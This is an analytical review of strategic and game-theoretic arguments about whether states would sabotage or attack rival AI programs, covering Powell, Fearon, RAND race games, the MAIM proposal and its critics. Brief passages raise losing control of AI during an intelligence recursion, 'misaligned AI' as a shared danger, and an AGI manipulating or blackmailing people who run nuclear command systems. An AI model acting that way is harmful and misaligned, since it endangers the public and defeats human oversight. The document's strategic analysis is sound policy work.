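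Even a successful attack might only delay the rival's program. Suppose the attacker keeps half the prize while the rival rebuilds and afterward gets the 0.15 it could have had by waiting. At a cost of 0.1, the attack is worth making only if the delay lasts at least eight periods. At a cost of 0.02, four periods are enough. If a period is a year, both are long delays in a field where the leading models change every few months. The lower-cost case also shows why a government might consider low-cost sabotage when it would never consider war.

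### The fear of being struck first

Powell shows that preemption, which responds to an expected attack, has the same structure as war over a slow change in power. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and this can shift the odds as much as years of economic growth. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarize the choice as striking first or letting the advantage pass to the opponent.

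Suppose that either of two states would have a 65 percent chance of winning a war if it struck first and a 35 percent chance if it were struck first. Whoever wins, each would lose a tenth of the value of the stakes by fighting. Striking first would then be worth 55 percent of the stakes on average, so a settlement must give each state at least that much to make a surprise attack unattractive. Those shares add up to 110 percent, so no settlement can hold, even though both states would prefer some settlements to war. If each state would lose a fifth of the stakes by fighting, each would need only 45 percent, and peaceful settlements would be possible again.

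Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case. Even in July 1914, when leaders overestimated the advantage of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would always want to attack, whatever they agreed. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely narrow the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous. AI systems that could disable an opponent's command networks might have this effect well before they made a first strike attractive by itself.

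### When a rival's program is hard to see

The models so far assume that each state knows exactly how strong the other is and will be. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) drop this assumption and also let a state choose whether to pursue more power. If its rival can observe investment in weapons perfectly, the state does not invest, because it knows the rival would attack before the weapons were ready, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present the finished weapons as a fait accompli. Its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapons program exists.

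Visibility prevents war in Debs and Monteiro's model because the rising state can stop rising, whereas in Powell's model two perfectly informed states can still go to war. Debs and Monteiro distinguish changes in power caused by economic growth from those caused by military investment. According to Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, growth rarely produces changes large and fast enough to cause preventive war.

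AI fits partly into both categories. A government can cancel a military project, but companies also develop AI to sell it, and a government that held them back to reassure a rival might give up a great deal of economic growth. The more AI resembles ordinary economic growth, the less a clear view of the rival's program will help prevent an attack.

Two models by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe examine when states attack. In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), a state may fight to keep a new military technology from its rival, and war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and lasting. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), one state can work on nuclear weapons while the other gets imperfect information about its progress. The observer can tolerate the program while a weapon seems distant, but attacks when its intelligence indicates that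 one is near. Waiting makes sense because the program might stall and make an attack unnecessary. But the decision then depends on estimating how close the rival is, which is what outsiders find hardest to judge about AI.

Artyom Jelnov, Yair Tauman and Richard Zeckhauser study the effect of intelligence more directly in *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder* (2017). In their model, one state may want a bomb, and its enemy uses an imperfect intelligence system to decide whether to attack. The quality of the intelligence matters to both states, since a state that expects to be found out has less reason to build a bomb.

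A small invented game shows how strong this effect can be. An indicator goes off for 80 percent of real programs. The government considers an attack worthwhile if it thinks a program is more likely than not. The rival gains 1 if it completes a program undisturbed, and loses 1 if the government attacks it, whether or not it was building anything. Each side mixes its choices so that the other cannot gain by changing its behavior. Cutting the rate of false alarms has the following effect:

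| | 20 percent false alarms | 5 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **How often the rival builds** | 20% | 6% |
| **How often the government attacks after an alarm** | 71% | 65% |
| **How often an attack occurs** | 23% | 6% |

The better indicator makes attacks much rarer, mainly because the rival builds less often. But in both columns, half of the attacks still hit a rival that was building nothing, because the rival builds just often enough to keep the government undecided about attacking after an alarm.

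The same improvement can have the opposite effect if the rival does not respond to it. In the earlier example of 100 programs, where the number near the threshold was fixed, the better indicator raised the chance that an alarm was right from 17 to 46 percent. A government that would attack only if that chance was at least 30 percent would hold back after an alarm from the worse indicator but attack after an alarm from the better one. Powell thinks something like this happened in the 1930s. Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and war became more likely as it learned that he wanted more than it was willing to concede.

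Better information therefore prevents an attack when it reassures a government that might otherwise have attacked on suspicion, or when the rival holds back because it knows it cannot hide. It prompts an attack when a government that would have waited learns that a large shift in power is close and that the rival will not stop. It can also prompt one by showing an attacker how to damage the program, which could raise the chance of success above a threshold like the 63 percent in the earlier example.

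This casts some doubt on Kreps's argument in the volume on the AGI race. She sees a long period of ambiguity before AGI as the main danger, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Transparency would ease false fears, but if a rival really is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, transparency would confirm the fear and speed would leave less time for concessions. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly argues that costly signals could solve the problem if uncertainty is its only cause, but that otherwise a state must also change its own future incentives.

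### Games of the AGI race

Researchers at RAND have built simpler games specifically about AGI. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose a careful pace or a faster, riskier one. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives the smaller amount *B*. If one races and the other is careful, the careful country still has a probability *x* of coming first, which is less than one half. If either races, both bear a cost *K* from the danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict. Both countries race whenever

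(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *K*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by racing while the other is careful. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is 0.25, this gain is 2. When the loss from the shared danger is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. When the loss is above 2, it is stable for both to be careful, but also for both to race, because a country that expects its rival to race will face the shared danger anyway. The two governments then need some way to assure each other that they will be careful.

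In that model, a country can outpace its rival but cannot attack it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds hostile action. In the first game, the United States and China can cooperate or sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons," which an AGI breakthrough might make possible, as well as repeated play and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition less stable.

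The least expected result is that repeated play may fail to produce cooperation, since repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting each punish today's betrayal tomorrow. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support a careful pace if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful work brings large benefits in the meantime. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight, but one who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate in the next round. If leaders think that losing the race to AGI would be equally final, the prospect of future dealings will do little to restrain them.

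Root's last game adds dangers that both countries share and that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These dangers could give both countries reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when *K* is large. Neither result shows that governments see the danger as shared, or as large enough to justify cooperation. A government that thinks its own laboratories are careful and its rival's are reckless might regard sabotage as a safety measure.

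### Conditions and probabilities

The models are most useful for ruling out weak arguments. One government could attack another's AI program even if both are rational and the attacker has no wish to conquer anyone. But a rival's growing strength is not enough reason to attack. The government must expect a large, sudden loss if it waits, the attack must be likely to work without doing the attacker much harm, and the rival must be unable to offer enough in return for peace.

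The models cannot be used to predict how often these conditions will be met. In the worked example, the choice to attack depended on whether the declining state's odds would fall to 0.05 or to 0.4, and nobody can measure this for AI. A government unsure which it faced would do better to attack than to wait if it put the chance of the larger fall above about 48 percent. Two governments with the same evidence might easily reach different estimates, one above 48 percent and one below it, and these estimates are inputs to the model.

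Real governments also differ from the calculating states in most of these models. Powell includes a version in which a faction in power prefers war to a settlement that would benefit the country, because victory would help it stay in office. Fearon admits that he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because the opponent stood firm, although rational leaders with private information should do so.

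Estimating the probability of an attack therefore requires judgments about particular leaders and technologies. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of war to be low, though they think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

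## The argument that rivals would sabotage an AI program

A government that expects no retaliation can justify sabotage for a smaller or less certain gain than it would need to justify war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a theory of AI rivalry on this difference. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state bidding for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation can deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

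### Why rivals would not wait

The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence would upset the balance of power. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and his coauthors compare such a state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In their later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja care less about any particular weapon than about how fast such a state could produce new ones.

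They expect this advantage to come from an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months, which matters little today, could become an enormous gap in capability during a recursion.

A state could also lose control of its AI during a recursion, since people would supervise very little of the work. On this argument, a rival has reason to feel threatened without knowing whether the leading state will keep control, because a state that controls a superintelligence can dominate everyone else, and an uncontrolled one threatens everyone, including the leading state's allies. Promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not help much, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would take any comfort from one made by the United States.

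Rivals would therefore want to sabotage the program, and they would be able to. Intelligence services already spy on foreign technology companies, and military cyber units prepare attacks on foreign computer systems, so a government could have its options ready before its leaders accepted any theory about superintelligence. Frontier AI depends on large, visible data centers and on laboratories with weak security. It also depends on advanced chips, whose supply chains a powerful state could block for months or years, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. A state racing for dominance must then expect to lose its program before finishing it, so it has little reason to start.

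Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that they cannot tell whether this argument is a prediction or a recommendation. It is both. A commenter defending the paper under their article explained that states can already cripple each other's AI projects and have reasons to, and that they should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

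The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the situation in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. But the two work quite differently:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a response** | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| **When the response comes** | After the attack | Before the program succeeds |
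| **What the response does** | Punishes the attacker | Stops or slows the program |
| **What has to survive** | The victim's ability to retaliate | Each state's ability to disrupt the other's program |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's weapons would survive, and its counterattack would almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They argue that MAIM lacks an obvious line, an attack the victim can see coming, a known attacker and a shared understanding, and that the other three features are uncertain.

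Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. Nothing has to survive a first strike, and a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. This answers some items on the list but not the others, because a saboteur still has to recognize a dangerous program and do it real damage.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first without retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. The comparison is a little unfair, since sabotaging a data center would leave the target's nuclear forces intact. But he is right that MAIM gives up what made nuclear deterrence comparatively calm, because a nuclear power could wait until it was attacked before responding, while a state that waits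 too long under MAIM has lost.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Strictly speaking, both are preventive, because neither requires evidence that the other side is about to attack. The original paper does use the phrase "preventive sabotage." Hendrycks and Khoja justify the word "preemption" by arguing that states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. This stretches "imminent" to cover having a capability as well as planning to use it.

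### Measures to keep it stable

Hendrycks and his coauthors do not think the threat of sabotage is safe by itself. They want states to agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses that starts with limited covert interference and rises through open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities. The early steps would give the target time to back down. Governments would also tell each other which AI projects they consider intolerable, tie those limits to specific security interests, and revise them as the technology changes.

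Supporters of MAIM also want states to avoid drastic hardening of their AI projects, because a state that put its data centers beyond the reach of sabotage would look as if it were preparing to break out. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race. They include building data centers far from important military and civilian sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more and would have less need for missiles.

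Finally, states would move from spying on each other to inspecting each other. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can replace it with something they can verify. They expect threats to help bring about this change, because governments rarely accept intrusive inspection without a strong reason.

The original paper suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular. (MIRI wants states to prevent the development of superintelligence altogether.) Without inspections, a state may be unable to tell whether its rival has crossed the line, and so may have nothing definite to threaten it over. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but this would be close to blackmail, which states have good reason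 to resist.

### Unclear red lines

Critics say that MAIM has no red line, a threshold that everyone can recognize and that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem." If the United States moves toward superintelligence in small steps, no single step seems to justify an attack. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also see no obvious moment to strike. They fear that each side would watch the other with something like paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

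Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a red line. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Courts also regularly enforce vague terms such as "reasonable." If two governments still misunderstood each other, a small act of sabotage would show the target that it had gone too far.

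They are right that deterrence can work without precise lines. But everyone would notice the event in the power grid example, whereas the automation of research happens gradually. Rendall and colleagues think that its early stages may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do. A government that wanted to object would have to decide what percentage of the work was too much. MIRI adds that this line comes very late, because a laboratory could go from acceptable use of AI programmers to a recursion with little warning. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of computing power.

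Using sabotage as a message also conflicts with the claim that MAIM does not need attribution. If a training run fails and the laboratory blames a software bug, nobody has been warned. The saboteur could privately admit what it did, but would then lose the deniability that made sabotage safer than a strike.

### Sabotage that only delays

If sabotage rarely does more than slow a program down, it may not deter anyone. MIRI points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing both but never stopping either. This is weak evidence, because the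 designers of an exercise largely decide how well sabotage works, but it agrees with what is known about the technology.

Rehman and his coauthors argue that a state that gives up its AI program in response to a threat loses about as much as it would if its rival carried out the threat, so it might as well continue and hope the rival doesn't act.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a program costs *k* to pursue and is worth *V* if it succeeds, and that sabotage would stop it with probability *q*. A state that gives up gets nothing, so it does better to continue if

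(1 − *q*)*V* > *k*.

If a successful AI program is worth ten times what it costs, sabotage has to work more than 90 percent of the time to deter a state from pursuing one, and no known method of sabotage is that reliable.

Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threat of sabotage at especially dangerous methods, above all a recursion, and leave slower development alone. A state that races then gives up a safer alternative. Suppose *V* is 10, *k* is 1, and the slower path is worth 4 with no risk of sabotage. Racing is better only if 10(1 − *q*) − 1 is more than 4, which requires sabotage to work less than half the time. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which raises *k* even if nobody attacks.

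This reply works only if the saboteur can tell the two paths apart and leaves the slower one alone. MIRI doubts that anyone can make this distinction, because a model that programs better will usually be better at AI research too. If threats against the program itself are too weak, a state might instead threaten wider punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which MIRI considers far more dangerous.

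### Dispersed and hardened facilities

A state could also make its program harder to hit. Wildeford and Delaney mention spreading training across many sites, putting data centers underground, and moving work elsewhere after an attack. Mazarr, recalling the RAND commentary, estimates that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets and thinks that neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons.

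Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting everything would take more time and effort than a state in a close race could spare. This is persuasive for the next few years and for the largest sites, but less so if smaller clusters can train dangerous models, which may be possible, judging by Anthropic's figures on training compute. A saboteur could slow a rival down without hitting every site, but it would have to know which ones mattered.

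Each government also has a reason to protect its own program while hoping that its rival's stays exposed. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missile defenses, which they limited by treaty in 1972. The United States withdrew thirty years later. No such treaty covers data centers, and some strategists recommend the opposite of what MAIM requires. For example, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend AGI Rideout in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and they too claim inspiration from what stabilized the Cold War.

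### Retaliation that spreads

The target of sabotage might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the threat of retaliation would deter them from sabotage. A missile attack would be even riskier, because Delaney thinks the United States could not be sure that a long-range missile from China carried a conventional warhead.

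Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the escalation ladder, which lets a state begin with a small action. They also argue that a government fighting for survival will accept risks it would otherwise refuse. But their own example of the power grid weakens their argument, because if a vague nuclear threat has kept rivals from attacking American infrastructure, it might also keep them from attacking American data centers.

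Covert action carries a different danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack had compromised its systems, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. Hendrycks and Khoja think that agreed limits would reduce the risk of escalation, but that depends on governments agreeing to them, which the United States and China have not done.

### What rests on evidence

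The claim that AI projects are easy to disrupt has the most evidence, at least if "disrupt" means delay. The claim that superintelligence would bring dominance is an assumption, and Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt it. Progress may stay gradual enough for rivals to keep up, a rival could steal the leading model, and well-protected nuclear forces might still deter a state that had superintelligence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, and to take years to turn into usable power.

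MAIM depends more on what leaders believe than on what is true, but there is little evidence that leaders believe a rival's AI will soon defeat them. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts generally see the competition as gradual and don't see a moment of defeat approaching. Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that spies and cyber units will prepare for sabotage is better supported than their prediction that leaders will order it.

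The weakest claim is that MAIM already operates. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which argues for MAIM to a general audience, predicts only that it will become the default. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. They offer this as proof of the danger, but it also suggests that fear of sabotage has not yet deterred the companies from the activity it is supposed to prevent. The absence of known attacks proves little either way, because there would also be none if nobody took the theory seriously.

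Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument, assuming the United States leads. He estimates a 70 percent or so chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

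The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China does serious damage and the United States does *not* back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is the outcome that critics of MAIM fear most. They leave out the case in which the threat works so well that China never has to attack, although that is what deterrence is meant to achieve. The numbers are also one analyst's judgments. If each were ten percentage points lower, the chance that China does serious damage and the United States does back down would be 15 percent. If each were ten points higher, it would be 39 percent.

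### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, published three months before the MAIM paper, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe a similar danger. They argue against the proposal that the United States should race to superintelligence in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. People who want to race believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman do not assess whether the first belief is true, but they point out that if both are, China and Russia have reason to attack an American project before it succeeds.

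Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they reject each of them:

- **Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence means.** But then they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **It keeps its progress secret.** A project of that size would be very hard to hide.
- **Its rivals think they can win.** They might then hold off, but only in a race so close that nobody could afford to be careful.

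Good security can make an AI program a more likely target. Rivals who cannot steal the research have more reason to use force, and a project that has gathered everything in one place for secrecy is easier to attack. With weaker security, rivals can steal the research and keep pace, so the race achieves little.

The argument relies on premises that advocates of racing already accept, so it does not need evidence that those premises are true. For the same reason, someone who wants a lead in AI for ordinary economic or military reasons can ignore it. Someone who expects China to take AI seriously later, and wants to be far ahead by then, can also ignore it, because the first of the three replies assumes that only a rival's race could justify an American one.

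Katzke and Futerman agree with Hendrycks and his coauthors that a bid for dominance invites attack, but they want states to agree not to make one and to verify that nobody does. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above one in nine.

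That threshold is very low, and it assumes that a state would gain little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident. If it were worth more than 10, restraint would never be the better choice, and the two states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to advocates of racing and disputes it, partly because one state's racing makes the other more likely to race. The paper favors cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence.

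Hendrycks and Khoja see verification as the eventual goal, but they doubt that wary governments would accept it without some way to stop a cheater, and they think the threat of sabotage provides one. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stand apart from the rest of the economy. Inspectors could find such a project, and a treaty might hold. But if the project grows out of the same data centers and models that companies use for ordinary business, both verification and sabotage run into the observability problem that Arnold described in AI Frontiers. Even then, an inspector who mistakes an ordinary project for a dangerous one does less harm than a saboteur who makes the same mistake.

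## The argument that states would hold back

In the arguments for MAIM and the Manhattan Trap, governments see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Other researchers doubt that governments would attack. Some think AGI would give its owner much less power than these arguments assume, and others think an attack would do too much damage to the attacker or achieve too little. In a 2025 study for RAND, Burdette and Demelash weigh both kinds of doubt and conclude that war over AGI is unlikely, but they also describe the beliefs that would make an attack most tempting.

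### Four variables

Burdette and Demelash organize the problem around four variables, which could push a government either way:

| | Attack more likely | Attack less likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected shift in power** | Large, fast and lasting | Small, slow or easy to reverse |
| **Effectiveness of an attack** | It would stop the program | It would only delay the program |
| **Cost of an attack** | Sabotage that nobody can trace | War with a nuclear power |
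| **Apparent inevitability of conflict** | The rival seems sure to attack, or to make extreme demands, once it is stronger | The rival seems likely to leave others alone |

The first three also matter in Powell's model of war. The fourth concerns the rival's intentions, which matter because leaders who expect a stronger rival to leave them alone have little reason to attack first.

An attack becomes likely only when several of these variables favor it. In the study's worst case, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, leaders would have to believe that AGI will leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them, and that force can prevent this without setting off an equally bad general war. Such leaders "might roll the iron dice" and attack. For the United States and China, the belief that they could avoid a general war is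 the hardest to hold, because both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, emphasizes speed. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack. Many AI researchers expect faster change. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But armies can be slow to adopt new technology, so faster research would not necessarily shift military power as quickly.

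### Preserving a monopoly on AGI

Burdette and Demelash analyze three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to war. They find that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one.

A state considering an attack to prevent a rival's AGI monopoly may hold back because it does not yet know whether the rival will succeed or how much AGI will matter. The rival is also probably at least as strong. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a "fast follower," letting Americans do the expensive early work and then copying the results and putting them to better use. An attack could destroy the research that China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

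A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and has seen some of what it can do. Its AI might also make an attack easier or more effective, for instance by finding weaknesses in a rival's networks. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes a more extreme form of the same temptation to attack, in which the owner of AGI launches a war of conquest before its rivals can build their own.

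The comparison is open to doubt because a monopolist that does nothing returns to rough equality with its rival, which it has lived with before, while a state that fails to prevent a monopoly may end up under its rival's control. The state losing the race therefore seems to have a stronger motive to attack, even if the winner has a better opportunity. The finding is plausible if opportunity matters more than motive, which it usually should when the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

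The finding also changes which state is the likely attacker. If the United States reached AGI first, it would have a monopoly to preserve, and its target would be a Chinese program that was about to catch up. Most discussion of MAIM instead concerns China sabotaging an American program.

Burdette and Demelash kept this finding when they revised their working paper. The first version compared the chances of preventive war in the two cases, while the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the chances of preventive attacks, which can include limited strikes. They also write that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military edge. The odds rise further if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops and adopts AGI first. The probability of war could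 still be low if few leaders hold those beliefs.

### How much military power AGI would bring

Several political scientists argue that leaders would be wrong to hold these beliefs. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, finds limits to two advantages that AGI might bring in war, better decisions and faster ones.

Opponents in war try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble that depended on deception. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might find the best gamble available, but Weisiger argues that it could still lose. He adds that the first military AGI would probably have blind spots, which a motivated enemy would look for.

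Speed would help more, but opponents adapt to it. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with electronic jamming and nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AGI would constantly have to replace its equipment, and factory output would limit what it could do. Even a decisive victory might not achieve its political aim. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

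In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon emphasizes that an idea is far from a working weapon. Even if an AGI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, train the units and make thousands of small decisions, often while disagreeing about who should bear the costs. He also guesses that AGI would favor defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would expose them. If so, AI would make Jervis's security dilemma milder. In another chapter, Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for the leader to exploit the gap. They also think uncertainty about the size and duration of a lead would discourage dramatic action.

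These arguments work well against the idea that AGI would bring instant conquest, but they are less convincing about what could happen over several years, particularly if AI systems also learned to design and run the factories. Weisiger says he is not equipped to judge how likely AGI is, and he extrapolates partly from the odd failures of 2025 AI systems.

Fearon also complains that when people argue for decisive strategic advantage, they can answer any defense a skeptic proposes by imagining a more capable AGI that defeats it. He compares this to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that it is hard to discuss policy usefully if AGI can do anything the laws of physics permit. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right that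 Fearon has not shown such powers to be impossible, but to justify an attack, a government would need some reason to think that a particular rival was about to acquire a particular power.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The most important power is the ability to defeat an opponent's nuclear forces. Fearon argues that an AGI would have to either destroy nearly all of the opponent's weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of those the opponent launched.

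The strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it under realistic conditions. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons hidden in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If each attempt is independent, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 percent. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9 percent raises the overall chance to 90 percent, which still leaves about a one in ten risk of nuclear retaliation. The attacker would have no good way to find out in advance which per-weapon figure was correct. Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defense would be even harder, because an opponent could overwhelm it or deliver weapons in some other way.

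The arithmetic would not help a defender if a single flaw affected its whole command network. Fearon expects nuclear states to respond by isolating their command systems more thoroughly from other networks, and he thinks an attack on communications would disable the weapons only temporarily. Weisiger goes further, saying an AGI would have no reliable way around such isolation. That seems too confident, because Stuxnet reached Iranian computers that had no internet connection. Fearon also admits he does not know what could be done about an AGI that manipulated or blackmailed the people who run the command system.

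If Fearon is broadly right, a state that won the race to AGI would have less control over nuclear rivals than its wealth would suggest. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by the United States. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The side that cares more can bid higher, so the stronger side lacks the advantage it would usually have in a wrestling match. A state defending its own survival would normally care more than a state trying to dominate it.

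Goldstein and Salib argue that the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If AGI breaks deterrence, they see grave danger whoever wins, because threatened states would take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate. The United States might let more people order a launch, in case an AI-enabled attack killed the president. Other states might build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically. Either measure would increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch, which would also endanger the state that won the race.

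The first possibility should reassure a state that is behind, but only about its own territory. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear powers do not normally threaten nuclear war over proxy conflicts, and they doubt that the United States could credibly do so over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. An AGI power might therefore win many smaller conflicts. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state could lose a great deal this way, but if it would not risk nuclear war to defend those interests directly, it would probably not risk one by bombing a nuclear power's data centers to protect them.

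The second possibility could make an attack more likely, because a government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a strong motive to act while it still can. But it could instead make its nuclear forces harder to find and destroy. Fearon recommends this and considers it feasible, although he warns that it could lead to arms racing and other dangers. He thinks a planned first strike would be unlikely even if a leader came to see one as more promising. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Strengthening nuclear forces is clearly better than starting a war, as long as a government believes it has time to strengthen them.

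### What leaders believe

Neither the skeptics nor their critics assume that leaders will judge AGI correctly. Weisiger concludes that military AI would be destabilizing only if leaders accepted exaggerated claims about its immediate effects, which is a large exception. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan is weak evidence of what a president would do in a crisis, but it does not suggest that he thinks second place would be tolerable. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he concedes that the US government has little influence over this because AI companies exaggerate to attract investment.

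Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become seems obviously right, but Burdette and Demelash's analysis implies that leaders who believe this advice are more likely to attack.

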